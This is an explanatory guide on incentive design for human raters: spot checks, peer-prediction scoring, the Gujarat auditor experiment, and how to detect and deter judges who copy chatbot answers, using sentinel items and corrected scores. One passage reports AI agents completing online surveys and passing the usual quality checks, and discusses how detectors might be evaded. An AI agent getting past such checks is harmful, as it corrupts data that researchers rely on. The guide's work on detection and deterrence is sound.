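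Fixed pay also gives a stronger guarantee, because at a check rate above 30%, reading is the best choice whatever the other judges do. Under peer scoring, the best choice depends on what a judge expects the others to do. If a judge is sure that everyone else reads, the 9 cents from peer scoring covers the effort of reading, even without checks. Making honest work the most attractive option for the whole group is harder, and Gao and colleagues' result concerns the checks needed for that.

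The proof covers every applicable peer-scoring rule known to its authors, including simple matching and correlated agreement. The paper also proves that, without any checks, no rule of this kind can guarantee that careful work pays best. An organiser who has only the judges' answers cannot tell whether a shared pattern comes from reading or from an easily seen signal such as length.

*Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020), a later summary of the work, says that a peer-grading system with fixed pay and spot checks worked well over three years in a large class.

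### When peer scoring may still save checks

Gao and colleagues assume that the organiser wants to save checks and does not mind how much the judges earn. That suits a class where the payment is a grade, or a website that awards badges. They also fix the payment for a right answer. In *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out that an organiser can reduce the necessary check rate almost to zero by raising that payment. If a right answer in the example earns $10 instead of $1, fixed pay needs a check rate of 3%. The mixed scheme still needs more, about 8%, but the difference may no longer matter much.

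The assumption about low-effort signals matters more. In the original proof, every judge can observe the same clue without effort, and the clue is unrelated to quality. The 2020 version also allows a clue that is related to quality, as long as judges agree on it more closely than they agree after careful work. For example, students might combine an essay's length, spelling and number of references, and arrive at similar grades without reading the argument.

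Xu and colleagues studied what happens without such clues. They measured a peer-scoring rule by its *spot check equivalence*, the share of items that an organiser would have to check to motivate judges equally well. In a simulated job with 50 judges making a moderate effort, two rules that reward matching answers motivated judges as well as checking more than 60% of the items would. For correlated agreement, the equivalent share was a little under 50%. The shares were much lower when everyone made little effort, because each judge's score then depended on other people's guesses.

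These figures come from a favourable setting. The simulated judges reported honestly what they saw, and those who made no effort answered at random instead of following a shared clue. The simulation also paid judges by rank, which tends to motivate effort more cheaply than adding up a payment for each item. Xu and colleagues accept that many real jobs contain clues of this kind, which take little effort to spot. When people rate chatbot answers, for example, it is much easier to judge how authoritative an answer sounds than whether it is true.

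For that kind of rating, fixed pay with spot checks is safer. Peer scoring is more attractive when raters who skip the work have no shared cue on which to base their answers, but an organiser can rarely be sure of that in advance.

### Checkers who make mistakes

The proof allows checkers to make random mistakes, but those mistakes weaken the incentive. If a checker is right with probability *q* on items with two options, each percentage point of accuracy a judge gains raises their agreement with the checker by only 2*q* − 1 points. With a 90% accurate checker, the incentive falls by 20%, and the organiser needs a bonus or check rate 25% higher to restore it. With a 75% accurate checker, the incentive falls by half.

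Checkers' mistakes do more harm when they lean one way. Suppose checkers miss 30% of real factual errors but never report a false one. If a judge is 60% sure of an error, there is only a 42% chance that the checker will report it, so the judge scores better by answering "no".

If the organiser knows how often checkers make each kind of mistake, the payments can correct for it. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, extend proper scoring rules to a stand-in for the truth with known biases. In this example, suitable payments would be:

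| Judge's answer | Checker says "yes" | Checker says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | $1.43 | $0 |
| "No" | −$0.43 | $1.00 |

A judge who is 60% sure of an error now expects 60 cents from "yes" and 40 cents from "no", the same as if the checker were perfect and a right answer paid $1. On a platform that doesn't allow fines, the organiser can add 43 cents to all four payments.

The correction works only if the error rates are accurate. The organiser can estimate them by mixing some gold questions into the checkers' ordinary checks. If the estimates are poor, improving the checking is better than adjusting the payments.

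### A hierarchy of judges

The number of direct spot checks has to grow with the number of judges. To avoid this, de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, arrange the judges in a tree:

1. A trusted person at the top judges ten items, one from each of the ten judges on the first level.
2. Each first-level judge also judges ten items, one from each of ten judges on the second level.
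3. The pattern continues to the bottom level, where each judge answers ten ordinary items.
4. Judges pay a penalty if their answer to a shared item differs from the answer of the person above.

Three levels hold 1,110 judges. A fourth level adds 10,000 more, and the person at the top still judges only ten items.

The incentive to work carefully holds at every level of the tree. First-level judges do best by working carefully because the person checking them is nearly always right. Second-level judges can then expect careful checkers too, and so on down. Since these checkers make some mistakes, the penalty has to be larger than it would be with perfect ones. If the organiser accepts a 10% error rate, the penalty must be 25% larger, and the same increase is enough at every level.

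Judges have to know which level they are on. In the tree of 1,110, the trusted person checks only ten judges, so someone who does not know their level will assume that an ordinary judge is checking them. If everyone else always answers "no", their best answer is also "no". If judges know their levels, the first ten know that the trusted person will check them, and the judges at each level below can work out how their own checkers will answer.

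Nobody needs to know who their checker is, and keeping this secret is safer because the two could otherwise agree on answers. Only a few people in the tree see each shared item, so these items don't become overexposed the way gold questions do.

This mathematical argument holds only if judges reason about the levels above them and are skilled enough on average, and if the organiser imposes penalties. In practice, a careless judge on the first level would weaken the incentive for ten people, who in turn check a hundred others. The organiser should put the most reliable people near the top and also test them with gold questions. A tree makes sense for an online course with thousands of students, but a job with 74 judges can use direct checks.

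### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the most thorough field test of spot checks, which they ran on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution, but the plant chose and paid the auditor. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant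 would have cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Roughly half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. The others had a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
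- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the 20% rate, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the second measurements. The most accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

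Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. These measurements allowed a direct comparison of the two groups.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles just under the legal limit, according to second measurements | 19% | 14% |
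| All pollutants, falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but the second measurements put 59% of the plants over it. The new system cut average under-reporting across all pollutants by nearly 70%. Some readings still clustered just under the limit, which shows that false reports continued.

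Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the improvement, so the estimate is sensitive to a few extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

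The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, on plants far over the limit, so plants slightly over it had little to fear from an accurate report.

### Why the Gujarat reforms are hard to separate

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part of the new system separately, so every plant under it received the whole package and the experiment cannot show what each part achieved. Some parts would probably have failed alone. If nobody had checked their work, auditors could have kept a higher fee without doing more. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency would still have won them customers if they had not been randomly assigned. Random assignment would have done little if the fee had not covered the cost of measuring.

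There are some clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors were probably reporting more honestly, but other changes at that time could have contributed. Checks seem to have mattered too. Late in the experiment, auditors whose work had recently been checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, where there had been no checks before.

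Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors.

Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its audit rules in 2012 and introduced them in 2015. According to 3ie (2019), an organisation that supported the study, the changes were random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors. That list does not include pay for accuracy, so the two-year results may not fully apply to the adopted scheme.

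The closest parallel to the Gujarat case is an outside labelling company that hires its own quality checkers. The Gujarat results suggest that an organiser who buys labels from such a company should pay the checkers directly and assign them at random, as well as checking a sample of their work.

### Advance warning and friendly checkers

Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its pollution controls or turn down its boiler on the day. Even an honest auditor would then have recorded less pollution than the plant usually produced. These temporary clean-ups may explain some of the gap between the auditors' readings and the second measurements, but they do not easily explain why so many reported readings fell just under the limit.

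Judges may accidentally get advance warning of a check if the software shows them that a checker has opened one of their items, so the organiser should lock the answers before drawing the sample. The auditors' response to recent checks also suggests that people notice where checking happens, so the checks should cover every type of item.

Checkers may agree with a judge to avoid having to write an explanation or argue with a colleague. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people taking second measurements might begin to collude with auditors if the checks continued for longer than their two-year study. The organiser can make collusion harder by hiding names, assigning checkers at random and having software compare the answers. The organiser can also test whether checkers report mistakes by occasionally giving them an item that the judge is known to have got wrong.

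A judge who works with the same checker for months can also learn that person's habits. If the checker penalises a rude tone but rarely looks up statistics, the judge can raise their score by watching for tone and ignoring statistics. Content moderators do this when they copy their auditors' mistakes. The organiser can compare how often the judge agrees with the usual checker and with other checkers. A judge who matches the usual checker 95% of the time but other checkers only 85% may be following one person's taste. Rotating checkers makes this harder to do and easier to detect.

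### Spending a fixed checking budget

Suppose the organiser of the example job can afford 200 answers from an expert who makes no mistakes. The job has 2,000 items and three judges per item, each of whom is right 90% of the time. The majority answer is wrong on about 56 items, and the judges disagree on about 540.

| Use of 200 expert answers | Judges' answers checked | Wrong majority answers found | Main weakness |
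|---|---|---|---|
| One answer each on 200 random items | 600 | about 6 | A checker's mistakes are hard to notice |
| Two answers each on 100 random items | 300 | about 3 | Half the check rate |
| One answer each on 200 items where judges disagreed | 600 | about 20 | Judges who copy one another escape |

Having one expert check each sampled item usually encourages more care than having two experts check half as many items. Even if the second expert made the checks perfect, halving the check rate would halve the incentive to be careful. A single checker's errors reduce that incentive by less than half if the checker is more than 75% accurate. The organiser still needs a few double checks to find out how accurate the checkers are.

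Checking disagreements corrects more of the final answers, but judges who know about this policy can avoid checks by agreeing, for example by all answering "no" every time. Gao and colleagues suggest making the chance of a check depend on the judges' answers to catch such groups. For instance, the organiser could check more items from any group whose members give the same answer unusually often. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) takes up the idea for peer grading.

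A reasonable plan is to spend about half the budget on random items and most of the rest on disagreements, leaving about ten answers for double checks. Only the random checks should affect pay, because a judge cannot avoid them by copying. Unlike checks on disagreements alone, they also give a fair estimate of how accurate the results are.

Bonuses may cost more than the checking. Checking 200 random items gives a check rate of 10%, the same as one gold question on a page of ten, so the bonus for each checked answer that is right must again be $2.25. Careful judges would earn about $1,215 in bonuses, compared with $667 in ordinary pay for the whole job. As with gold questions, it may be cheaper to use the results to decide who gets more work.

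The organiser also has to divide expert time between spot checks and gold questions. In the example job, 100 gold questions take about 350 expert answers to write and yield about four test results per expert answer, compared with three from a spot check. These yields are close, so the choice should depend on other differences. Gold questions give immediate results, so they are useful for the entry quiz and for removing people who guess. Spot checks are better for long jobs, where judges have time to share the gold answers.

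## Keeping judges from handing the work to AI

Judges who wanted to skip the reading used to have to guess, copy someone else or rely on a crude clue such as an answer's length. A chatbot now gives them a plausible answer to most items in seconds. If all the judges in the example job paste in its answers, the organiser has paid $667 for labels they could have generated with the same chatbot for very little.

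### How common AI use is

Some tasks attract *AI agents*, programs that open and complete a task with no person involved. Others go to people who ask a chatbot for some or all of the answers. The two problems need separate estimates, because a check that detects a program controlling the browser may miss a person copying text from another window.

The best-known estimate of chatbot use among crowd workers is 33% to 46%, from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). It covers workers on Mechanical Turk who were asked to summarise research abstracts, and it combines keystroke records with the results of a program trained to recognise AI-written text. In July 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reported AI use in about a third of 168 summaries by workers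 on Prolific. The program used in that study classed 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text, and 9% when the worker had not. The program had no information about the copying, so this difference makes the estimate more credible.

Summarising is slow for people and easy for chatbots, so these figures should not be applied to a job that needs one click per item. However, chatbots have become far better and more popular since 2023.

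In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI use. This figure doesn't measure the share of workers who use AI, and researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

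AI agents seem to be much rarer. Sean Westwood, a political scientist, showed in 2025 that they can complete online surveys and pass the usual quality checks. To find out how often they do, Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. According to *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, their detector flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses were poor and inconsistent, more like the output of scripted bots than of chatbots.

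Prolific has a financial interest in this result because it sells access to survey respondents. It also funded the study, built the detector and employs two of the authors. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Westwood declined to collaborate and has objected that outsiders cannot verify the findings because Prolific has not given them the detector. The study used people with high approval ratings, so a less selective sample might contain more agents.

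In Prolific's own test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 2.4% (at 95% confidence). That is more than the share flagged outside Mechanical Turk, so all of those flags could be false alarms. The number of agents the detector missed is harder to estimate, because the 125 AI surveys came from only five systems, one of them Prolific's own, and an agent built to avoid detection may get past it more often.

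The study found that differences in human answer quality between types of platform mattered several times more than agents or chatbot use. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a similar conclusion by the researcher Litman, whose studies from 2018 to 2023 traced poor data on Mechanical Turk mainly to people, though chatbots were not widely available for most of that period.

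None of these figures covers the rating of chatbot answers, but judges use AI there too. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". Another admitted to using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

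Cox obtained an internal document that tells reviewers not to use AI detectors because they are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for signs such as repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work, and must not tell contractors why they are under suspicion. Keeping the reasons secret makes the signs harder to evade, but also makes a false accusation harder to answer. The article doesn't give a rate of AI use, and a few interviews would not be enough to estimate one.

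### Why accuracy pay stops working

Many organisers now show judges an AI suggestion and ask them to correct it. A bonus for right answers gives judges little reason to check the suggestion, because it is usually right.

Suppose checking a suggestion takes 30 cents' worth of effort and always reveals any mistake, and the organiser scores every answer. Checking raises a judge's accuracy only when the AI is wrong. The bonus for a correct answer must therefore be at least 30 cents divided by the AI's error rate to meet the effort condition.

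| AI error rate | Smallest bonus per correct answer | Bonuses for 1,000 items | AI mistakes corrected | Bonuses per mistake corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3 | $3,000 | 100 | $30 |
| 5% | $6 | $6,000 | 50 | $120 |
| 1% | $30 | $30,000 | 10 | $3,000 |

Checking 1,000 items takes only $300 worth of effort. If the AI gets 1% of them wrong, a judge who accepted every suggestion would collect $29,700 of the $30,000 in bonuses, so most of the money rewards the judge for the AI's accuracy. If the organiser scores only one answer in ten, each bonus has to be ten times as large to keep the same incentive.

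The business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary of their research, an organisation may reasonably respond by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert, or by dropping human checks and accepting occasional failures.

A field experiment with recruiters supports the idea that better AI can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés, some with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one, spent less time on each résumé, and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

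### Why a cleverer formula does not help

An organiser might hope to avoid these costs with a pass mark or some other formula. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy can keep judges working at a limited cost as the AI improves. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a judge who makes effort *e* catches a share *q*(*e*) of its mistakes. The judge's accuracy is then 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).
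2. Extra effort raises accuracy by only *p* times the increase in *q*. To make that effort worthwhile, expected pay has to rise with accuracy at a rate of at least some constant divided by *p*.
3. A judge's own error rate can never be higher than *p*. If the same rule has to work for every value of *p*, the slope of pay at accuracy *x* must therefore be at least *C*/(1 − *x*), where *C* depends on the effort the organiser wants.
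4. Adding up that slope from zero to *x* gives *C* × ln(1/(1 − *x*)), which grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

Expected pay must therefore grow at least in proportion to log(1/*p*), and faster if judges dislike risk. If judges get a fixed bonus per correct answer, it must grow in proportion to 1/*p*. When the AI's error rate *p* falls from 10% to 1%, log(1/*p*) doubles, while 1/*p* rises tenfold. The theorem applies to pay based on ordinary gold questions, spot checks and agreement with other judges, as long as the AI makes mistakes at its usual rate on the scored items.

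The proof assumes that the organiser cannot impose fines and must use one payment rule for all error rates. An organiser who knows the error rate can pay much less. If it is 1%, they could pay a bonus only for a perfect batch of 100 items. A judge who accepts every suggestion has a 37% chance of a perfect batch, while one who checks everything is certain to get one. Checking the batch takes $30 worth of effort, so a bonus of about $48 is enough to make checking worthwhile, compared with $3,000 when the organiser pays for each correct answer.

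This has the same drawback as double or nothing, because one slip, or one error in the answer key, costs a careful judge the whole bonus. The organiser also needs to know the right answer to all 100 items. If the AI improves to a 0.1% error rate, the batch has to grow to about 1,000 items to keep the incentive equally strong.

### Sentinel items

A *sentinel item* is a test item on which the organiser knows that the AI's suggestion is wrong. Yin and colleagues propose mixing such items into the job at random and paying a bonus for each one that a judge answers correctly. If checking always reveals the mistake, it pays for itself when

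share of sentinel items × bonus ≥ cost of checking.

This condition does not depend on the AI's usual error rate. If 5% of items are sentinels and checking costs 30 cents, a bonus of $6 per sentinel caught is enough. A judge who accepts every suggestion earns no bonuses, so the organiser no longer pays for the AI's accuracy. The example job, with 6,000 ordinary answers, would need about 316 sentinel answers and $1,900 in bonuses. Paying for every correct answer instead would cost $180,000 if the AI were wrong 1% of the time.

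The model leaves out judges who change correct suggestions. On a yes-or-no item, a judge who always contradicts the AI catches every sentinel without reading anything. The organiser can prevent this by pairing each sentinel with a gold question on which the AI is right, and paying the bonus only if the judge answers both correctly. Judges who always accept or always contradict the AI then earn no bonus. A judge who flips a coin still passes a quarter of the pairs, so the bonus has to rise from $6 to $8.

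### Can judges recognise sentinels?

Sentinels work only if judges can't recognise them without checking the suggestion. Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make them. The organiser can reuse genuine AI mistakes that people corrected in the past, which look exactly like the mistakes judges need to catch but may be in short supply. Or the organiser can alter correct suggestions, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce kinds of mistakes the AI never makes. When the answer is a number, a small change may fall within what a careful judge would accept, while a large one may be obvious at a glance.

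If judges learn to spot some sentinels, they have less incentive to check the remaining items, because they will think those items are less likely to be sentinels. If they put that chance at 4% instead of 5%, the bonus has to rise from $6 to $7.50 to compensate. If they can spot every sentinel before checking, they have no reason to check anything else.

A judge can also find altered suggestions by checking them against another chatbot's answers. This also catches some of the AI's genuine mistakes, but not those that both chatbots make. To guard against such cross-checking, the organiser can run candidate sentinels through several popular chatbots and keep those that they all get wrong. These become harder to find as chatbots improve, and the organiser must make sure that careful people can still answer them correctly.

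Sentinels, the items that the AI gets wrong, are also useful when the organiser does not supply an AI but suspects that judges are using their own. Yin and colleagues warn that choosing them can change the mix of items in the job. The organiser should therefore leave sentinels out when estimating, for example, how many chatbot answers contain errors.

Yin and colleagues tested their method only on simulated judges, who responded to pay as the model assumes. In a task based on a US political survey, it estimated public approval as well as the alternatives did for about 80% less money. It still did better when simulated judges responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the organiser expected, so it can tolerate some error in its assumptions about pay. The tests don't show whether real people would check more carefully or how quickly they would learn to spot sentinels.

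### How shared chatbots defeat peer scoring

Peer scoring rewards judges who use the same chatbot, because they can get matching answers with little effort. When "yes" and "no" are right equally often, two judges who paste in identical answers score 0.50 per item under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with 0.18 for two honest judges who are each right 80% of the time.

Even a judge who is the only one using a chatbot may gain. If the chatbot is 90% accurate and the partner is an honest judge who is 80% accurate, the copier scores 0.24. The honest judge's score also rises to 0.24, so the organiser cannot tell from their scores which of them did the reading.

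Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt correlated agreement, the version of peer scoring for several possible answers, to remove this advantage. With two possible answers, their method works like this:

1. The organiser runs an AI on the items and sorts them into those where it answers "yes" and those where it answers "no".
2. Within each group, the organiser scores judges by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, so the deduction always comes from an item on which the AI gave the same answer.
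3. The organiser averages the two results, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the items.

Judges who copy the same AI output give the same answer to every item in a group. They match on every comparison, so the deductions cancel the points and they score 0. Honest judges sometimes disagree with the AI, and they keep some points for agreeing with each other about which items it got wrong.

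Suppose the AI is 90% accurate, so that "yes" is right for 90% of the items in its "yes" group. Two honest judges with 80% accuracy give the same answer on 68% of the items they share. Because most items in the group have the same right answer, the judges' answers to different items also match 61.5% of the time. Their score is the difference, about 0.06. The table shows how this score falls as the AI improves, and how much a point must be worth to cover the extra effort of reading, which is 9 cents in the example job.

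| Accuracy of the organiser's AI | Honest judges' score per item | Smallest payment per point |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.12 | $0.78 |
| 90% | 0.06 | $1.39 |
| 95% | 0.03 | $2.63 |
| 99% | 0.007 | $12.63 |

This is much the same problem as with paying judges for accuracy. As the AI improves, human judges add less information, and rewarding them for what they add costs more.

The correction also depends on the organiser guessing which chatbot judges use. Suppose two judges both copy a different chatbot, which is also 90% accurate but makes its mistakes independently of the organiser's AI. They score about 0.30, nearly five times as much as honest judges. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating each judge's score with several likely chatbots and using the lowest.

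### Tests of the corrected score

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two sets of human labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had marked 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people had compared pairs of chatbot answers to 10,461 requests. The researchers collected answers to the same items from five AI models.

Separate answers from the same model were still related after the correction, so a judge who asks the chatbot again will usually score above zero. However, when the organiser and the copier used the same model, human judges agreed with one another more than with the AI. That is enough to make honest work pay better than copying the AI or guessing, whether on some items or all of them. It does not rule out more elaborate cheating, such as reading an item and combining one's own answer with the chatbot's.

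The researchers then replaced some judges' answers with AI answers, random answers or mostly the most common label. For each scoring method, they measured the chance that a randomly chosen original judge would score higher than a randomly chosen simulated cheater. The results for cheaters using GPT-4 were:

| Labels | Simple matching | Correlated agreement | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 66% | 84% | 85% |
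| Offensive | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic | 60% | 89% | 91% |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 65% | 70% | 85% |

The correction made a large difference only for the preferences, where it helped most when the mix of cheaters was hard to handle. In the worst tenth of trials, the chance was 77% or less with the correction, compared with 43% or less for correlated agreement, worse than a coin toss. Older methods did well when few judges used AI or when they used different models, because the AI users' answers then stood out from the rest.

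The test treats all the original judges as honest, though some may have cheated. All five models are much weaker than those judges can use in 2026. Zhang and colleagues warn that if AI becomes much better than people at a task, the remaining agreement between people may reflect shared mistakes, which the method would then reward. The method therefore best suits questions of human preference or taste, and even there a score should not be the only reason for removing a judge.

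### Bans and obstacles

A simpler approach is to ask judges not to use AI and to make using it inconvenient. In July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the summarising task. Some versions showed the text as an image or disabled copying and pasting. Some asked workers to write in their own words, and others told them directly not to use a chatbot. The table shows the estimated share of summaries written with AI.

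| Instruction | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use AI, combined with an obstacle to using it, cut AI use by over 40%, while vaguer wording had no clear effect. Each version had only about 80 workers, so small differences between versions mean little. The obstacles have probably become less effective since the study, because chatbots can now read images and are built into many devices.

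Among summaries that appeared to be human, those written after the direct request contained fewer of the keywords that carry essential information, and the researchers could not say why. Disabling copy and paste removes a useful clue to AI use, since an organiser can no longer see who copied the text.

Asking workers afterwards whether they used a chatbot is unreliable. 31 workers finished impossibly fast or pasted in text from a chatbot's web page, so they had almost certainly used one, but only 11 admitted it. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that strict rules may make people even less willing to admit it.

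Organisers already use these measures widely. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, about two-thirds of the researchers who had seen AI use and taken precautions gave warnings, and a third disabled copy and paste. They still found AI-written answers, though the survey cannot show how many more there would have been without the precautions. Some respondents recommended short, interesting tasks and fair pay, which give judges less reason to use a chatbot. Others preferred a small group of judges they could supervise.

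*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, likewise rates supervised and identity-verified settings as lower risk than text-heavy online tasks. It also notes that nobody has independently tested platforms' countermeasures against people trying to evade them. An organiser who needs unaided human answers should therefore pay for supervision before technical obstacles.

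### Paying people not to rely on AI

If the AI is part of the task, the organiser wants judges to follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias in the Loop*, where 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some could earn a bonus for accuracy, and some had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's.

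The bonus had no consistent effect, perhaps because extra care seldom changes the answer or because people do not notice the incentive. Those who had to supply a correction accepted more of the AI's mistakes, presumably because saying "correct" saved them work. Overall accuracy with and without this requirement differed by only about two percentage points. An organiser can avoid making acceptance the easier choice by asking for a brief reason whichever answer the judge gives, or by having somebody else make the corrections.

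People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptics caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall. An organiser could include some sceptics in each group of judges, but if they chose only people who say they distrust AI, applicants would soon learn to say so.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tried paying people to work without the AI. Their starting point is that a sensible person will accept its answer when

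AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − (cost of effort ÷ stakes),

where the stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. If a judge is right 85% of the time, effort costs 3 cents and the stakes are 20 cents, accepting is better whenever the AI is at least 70% accurate. The judge then follows a worse adviser because thinking is not worth the trouble.

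To test whether a bonus could correct this, they asked 180 people to identify objects in distorted photographs within five minutes. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence, and could accept the answer or choose to solve the item alone. The researchers divided people equally among three payment rules with the same maximum total:

| Payment rule | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Average items completed |
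|---|---|---|---|
| 6p for each right answer | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving any item alone | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving an item alone when the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

People received the bonus only if their answer was right. Many gamed the second rule by choosing to solve an item alone and then giving the AI's answer. Their answers matched the AI's in this way 38% of the time, compared with 17% under the first rule. Some said they did this for the bonus even when they agreed with the AI. Honest work can also produce a match, so the 38% figure does not show how often people cheated.

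The targeted bonus helped most on the images that people usually identify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57%. The overall gain of one point is less certain. Holstein and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but two groups of 60 people who each judge about 25 images can easily differ by that much by chance. People also worked more slowly under the targeted bonus. Multiplying the averages in the table gives about 15 right answers per person, compared with 16 under the ordinary rule.

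An organiser using such a bonus should therefore limit it to items where the AI is often wrong, and hide the AI's answer until judges have given their own. Otherwise, judges can collect payment for independent work by copying the AI's answer. The AI's confidence also has to be a reliable guide to its accuracy, or the bonus will lead judges to focus on the wrong items.

### When to allow AI help

Whether AI help is a problem depends on what the organiser wants to learn. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, only 14 of 120 researchers said crowd workers should never use AI. About half accepted it for some purposes, such as correcting grammar or finding facts, and a third accepted it without restriction when a study is about how people use AI.

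If a task asks for people's own preferences, opinions or experiences, AI suggestions can change what the organiser is trying to measure. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers reviewed AI labels for subjective questions about texts. The suggestions did not save time, and they moved people's labels towards the AI's. The rarest label in one category became nearly five times as common.

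Labels like these also make the AI look better than it is. When the researchers scored GPT against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, its performance score was 0.32 higher on average than against labels from unassisted people. Organisers who use human ratings to evaluate or train a chatbot should therefore not show judges its opinion first, and they have good reason to forbid outside AI as well.

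For factual work, banning AI may make the answers worse. Someone checking a chatbot's claim about a chemical reaction may find the source faster with AI. The organiser can allow this but require judges to check the source themselves and report which tool they used and for what. Judges should not lose pay for reporting this honestly, or they will stop doing so. The organiser can withhold AI suggestions from a random share of items to measure how much the suggestions change the answers, and use sentinels to test whether judges still check the suggestions.

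If an AI is more accurate than the available judges on every kind of item, the organiser may not need judges to repeat its work. Judges are more useful on the kinds of item where the AI often fails. Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of 2,000 items, and 80 of those 100 mistakes fall within 200 items of a recognisable kind. If checking an item takes effort worth 30 cents and always finds the mistake, reviewing those 200 items takes $60 of effort and corrects 80 mistakes, while reviewing the other 1,800 takes $540 and corrects 20. The AI is wrong on 40% of the difficult group, so an ordinary bonus of 75 cents per correct answer is enough to make checking those items worthwhile. The organiser still needs random spot checks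 on the rest, because the AI may start to fail on items that used to be easy.

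## Spotting gaming in the data and acting on it

Spot checks cover only a sample, but the organiser also has a record of every answer each judge gave and how long it took. Gaming often produces patterns in this record. Honest work can produce similar patterns, so the organiser needs to know how often each one occurs in honest work.

### Five signs and their innocent causes

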